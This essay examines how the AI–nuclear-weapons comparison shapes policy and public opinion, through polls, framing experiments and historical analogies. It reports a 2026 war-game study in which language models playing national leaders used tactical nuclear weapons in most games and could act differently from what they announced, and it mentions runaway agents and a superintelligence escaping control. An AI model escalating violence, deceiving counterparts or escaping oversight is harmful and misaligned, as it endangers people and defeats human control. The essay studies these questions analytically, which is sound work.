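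An AI disaster could lead governments to cooperate or to compete. If runaway agents shut down hospitals in several countries, governments might agree on reporting rules as quickly as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. If an army used AI to switch off a rival's power grid and won a war, other armies would want the same system. AI accidents are also easier to hide than Chernobyl was, because they release no radiation for other countries to detect, as Sweden did in 1986. A government that expects to keep an accident secret has less reason to sign a reporting agreement.

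Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes will keep costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants researchers to work out beforehand, in concrete scenarios, how such an error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could work through some of these scenarios in their dialogue and use them to list the incidents that the channel should cover.

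## What the comparison does to public understanding

Most people encounter the nuclear comparison in a headline or a single sentence from an executive, while officials can examine it slowly. Critics and advocates both make confident claims about how audiences react. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, hoped its short statement naming nuclear war would make the worst risks easier to discuss. Surveys and experiments can test such claims, but researchers have tested only a few.

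### What Americans made of the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities (2023), an American research organisation, showed the statement to 2,407 US adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after it came out. After adjusting the sample to match the population, the organisation estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed.

People can want governments to make preventing an AI disaster a priority even if they think one is unlikely, so their support doesn't show that they consider AI as dangerous as nuclear war. In one poll, 68 percent worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most. The most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1 percent. The median was 15 percent, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 26 percent.

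Everyone in the poll saw the words "pandemics and nuclear war", so the poll can't show whether those words persuaded anyone. A pollster could test this by randomly giving half the respondents a version without them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that opponents most often said other problems mattered more. Another 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 percent said people would keep AI under control. The comparison may have caused some of the complaints about priorities by prompting people to rank AI against dangers they find more pressing.

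### How the question changes the answer

Polls that ask about both AI and nuclear war show very different gaps between the two, and they use different question formats. In 2023 YouGov had Americans rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens surveyed between 14 and 16 August chose up to three causes from a list. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults for the single most likely cause, and in a separate British survey it let people name causes without a list.

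| Poll | What people did | Nuclear war or weapons | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | Rated each threat separately | 66% concerned | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Chose up to three causes | 55% | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities, UK | Named causes unprompted | 42% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose one cause | 42% | 4% |

Nuclear war ranks above AI in every row, by a factor of 1.4 in the first and more than ten in the last. Those two polls come from the same country and year, but they ask different questions. People who rate each threat separately can express concern about all of them, but if they must choose only one, the poll doesn't count those who would put AI second. An advocate can therefore quote 46 percent and a sceptic 4 percent, and both will be reporting a poll accurately.

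The word "concerned" also makes poll results harder to interpret. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults on 20 November how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone who thinks this almost impossible could still answer "very concerned", because it would be terrible if it happened. Answer scales affect the results too. When Rethink Priorities offered verbal options in April 2023, 66 percent called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in June, only about 13 percent put the chance at zero, though the June question also covered a longer period.

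The comparison became more common after 2023, but concern about extinction didn't clearly rise with it. By late 2024, 36 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. A separate YouGov figure of 41 percent isn't comparable, because the question was about "a technology" rather than AI.

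The most recent of these polls asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is too strong, since voters can care about an issue outside their top two, but evidently many people who think AI will probably cause human extinction don't make it a political priority.

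### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The best evidence on the *Nature* editors' worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

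The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The items were real news that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style wouldn't affect the answers.

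Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

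| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
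| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised fears of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. Ratings did fall in one comparison, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. People in every group of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

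Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought soon after reading a few headlines and found no consistent sign of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the study didn't measure how ministers, editors or research funders spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with one AI bill to write has to choose which risks to prioritise.

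Raising concern may also do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. They work for advocacy and campaign groups, so they have a professional interest in which message works. But their conclusion fits Jain's poll and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

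### The missing experiment

Hoes and Gilardi varied whether headlines were about extinction, not whether they compared AI with nuclear weapons. No published experiment appears to have given one group a warning about AI with a nuclear comparison and another group the same warning without it. Nobody therefore knows how much the comparison itself changes people's views, or in which direction.

The closest test of arms-race language is a 2018 survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe with 2,000 American adults. They told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read a short article. One version urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned of catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk, and a third combined that warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for everyone's good. Only the warning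 on its own clearly changed opinions. Zhang and Dafoe estimated that it caused a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Even the control group read about an arms race, so this experiment can't show what effect the phrase has. It does suggest that hearing about a race doesn't necessarily make people support racing, since a warning about the same race made them less keen on military investment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how politicians use race language to oppose regulation, such as Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America should "outrace" China instead of burdening developers with European rules. This is good evidence of what politicians argue, but it doesn't show whether voters are convinced.

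### How an analogy could change a judgement

Research on metaphors for crime suggests how a nuclear comparison might affect public views of AI. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. The report described crime as a beast ravaging the city for some readers and as a virus for others. In one version, 71 percent of those who read "beast" wanted more policing and punishment, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". Both groups saw the same crime figures, and few people thought the metaphor had influenced their answers.

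Later work made this result less certain. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in four experiments, adding a group that read no metaphor and, in some experiments, asking for opinions beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever word they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared, and argued that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime. A single metaphor can apparently change judgement under some conditions, but not reliably.

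Government officials may be more susceptible, because they use the same analogy for months. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied America's 1965 decisions to fight in Vietnam. He found that analogies helped officials define the problem, assess the stakes and decide what to do, and also judge each option's chances of success, morality and risks. They inferred from the Korean War that American troops could stop a communist takeover, but that China might enter the war if the United States pushed too hard. Khong argues that this helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and an all-out attack. George Ball, a senior diplomat, preferred the comparison with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but lost the argument.

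Khong also found that officials chose analogies by surface resemblance and kept them even when others pointed out differences. An official who thinks of AI as a bomb might come to see a rival government as the opponent and control of materials as the remedy, without changing their estimate of the danger. A survey that asks only how worried people are wouldn't detect this. But Khong's explanation is harder to test than a psychologist's, because historians can't observe what officials would have decided in 1965 if the Korean War hadn't happened. It also concerns a small group of decision-makers rather than the public.

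### AI like a nuclear weapon and AI in nuclear command

"AI and nuclear weapons" can refer to two different dangers. AI might be as destructive as nuclear weapons, or it might make nuclear war more likely because armed forces use it in warning, planning or launch decisions. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not protect against a superintelligence that escapes control, and old software could still misread a radar signal after a halt to training new models.

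Kimball warns that AI in nuclear command may give commanders under pressure lists of options that leave out more creative solutions, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. Neither problem requires an especially powerful AI, and a mediocre system that gives wrong answers confidently might be worse than an excellent one.

It isn't clear how many people confuse these dangers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), based on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, raises the possibility that worries about autonomous weapons could dominate how people see all military AI. A single vivid case, such as the one the press covered in February 2026, could have a similar effect here.

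### The King's College London study

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the one they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell.

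In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones intended for military targets. In 76 percent, a model at least threatened to attack the other country's homeland. A player reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Two of those were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen, and Gemini chose the third. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions.

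Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and won none of them. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 percent. A test without a deadline would have made it look safe. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He also describes the games as deliberately artificial, with made-up states and victory conditions.

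### What happened to the 95 percent

The 95% figure spread in several versions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats in the headline, but later quotes Payne using it for tactical strikes. Both uses are correct, because both sides made nuclear threats in 20 games and at least one side used tactical weapons in 20. The matching counts made it easy to confuse threats with attacks.

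Other coverage was less accurate. The OECD ran an AI-generated summary under the headline *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), which is defensible only if any tactical strike counts as nuclear war. Slashdot's headline, *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, wrongly presents the models as advisers, when they were playing national leaders. The *New York Post* called the models more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts", but no humans played Payne's games.

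P. W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, also misreports the figure in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a percentage of games, not decisions. The models made roughly 650 decisions, many of them conventional.

Singer's criticism doesn't depend on the number. He argues that no leader will hand a machine the most important decision of their life, or blindly follow its advice. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in China only one man can order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests the Chinese military made to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He would rather researchers and funders studied how AI can make humans more likely to start a war, by fuelling arms races, spreading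 false information and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

Human control of nuclear weapons is a more convincing answer to fears about delegating launch decisions to AI than to fears about AI advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". His concern is that models already advise human strategists, and a leader who rejects every recommendation can still be choosing from options that a model helped to write. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay objects that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran more realistic simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, in which sides used nuclear weapons when they were losing a regional war and usually kept that use limited. His simulations also relied on language models,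 though Keay says tabletop exercises with human players supported the finding about when a side would first use nuclear weapons.

Whoever is right, the study is about how models play a war game, and readers who take it as evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons have misunderstood it.

### Does it make control look too easy?

Kahn and Horowitz think the nuclear comparison leads people to overestimate how well governments could stop models from spreading. Khong's work makes this plausible for officials, since an analogy usually implies a remedy. It's a guess for the public, because someone who hears "nuclear" may think of inspectors and treaties or, just as easily, of an arms race that nobody could stop. The 8.8 percent of opponents who expected people to control AI gave that as a reason to reject the 2023 statement, so the comparison hadn't persuaded them that AI needed nuclear-style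 controls.

A defender of the comparison can reply that nuclear history, told in enough detail, corrects both false hope and fatalism. It includes North Korea's bomb as well as the countries that gave up their weapons programmes, and it shows that governments have limited a dangerous technology without controlling it perfectly. A lecture or a long article has room for this detail, but a listener who hears only that AI needs "an IAEA" doesn't get it.

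### Does it encourage all-or-nothing thinking?

The 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that the comparison revives the stark choices of the early Cold War. The little evidence available suggests that ordinary people resist such choices. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, participants could become more worried about extinction and remain just as worried about bias. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 29 percent of those who wanted the United States to cooperate with China also wanted it to spend more on military AI, and answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. But neither study asked people to choose between policies such as banning superintelligence and regulating it, where all-or-nothing thinking would do the most damage.

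The best defence of the comparison is that it conveys seriousness more quickly than most others would. A listener who has never heard of model weights already knows that nuclear weapons can kill millions of people and that governments don't leave them to the market. This helps to get a subject onto an agenda, but it helps much less in choosing a policy, because the comparison creates the same alarm whether the proposal is to require safety tests or to bomb data centres.

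### Is it advertising?

Some critics suspect that executives compare their product to the bomb because the comparison makes it sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes a common version of this charge, which is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and that the hype distracts from present harms. The paper points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, the money wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

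The suspicion that such warnings are advertising is still reasonable in particular cases, such as Sam Altman's 2017 warning about China, which one official came to see as a sales pitch. But the warnings don't seem to have worked well as advertising to the public. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 38 percent of Americans felt negative about AI and 24 percent felt positive. Investors and governments may react differently, which a poll of the public can't measure.

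A warning can be true whatever the speaker's motive, and many signatories of the 2023 statement had no AI product to sell. Such warnings can backfire on companies that do sell AI, as Anthropic's did in its dispute with the Pentagon.
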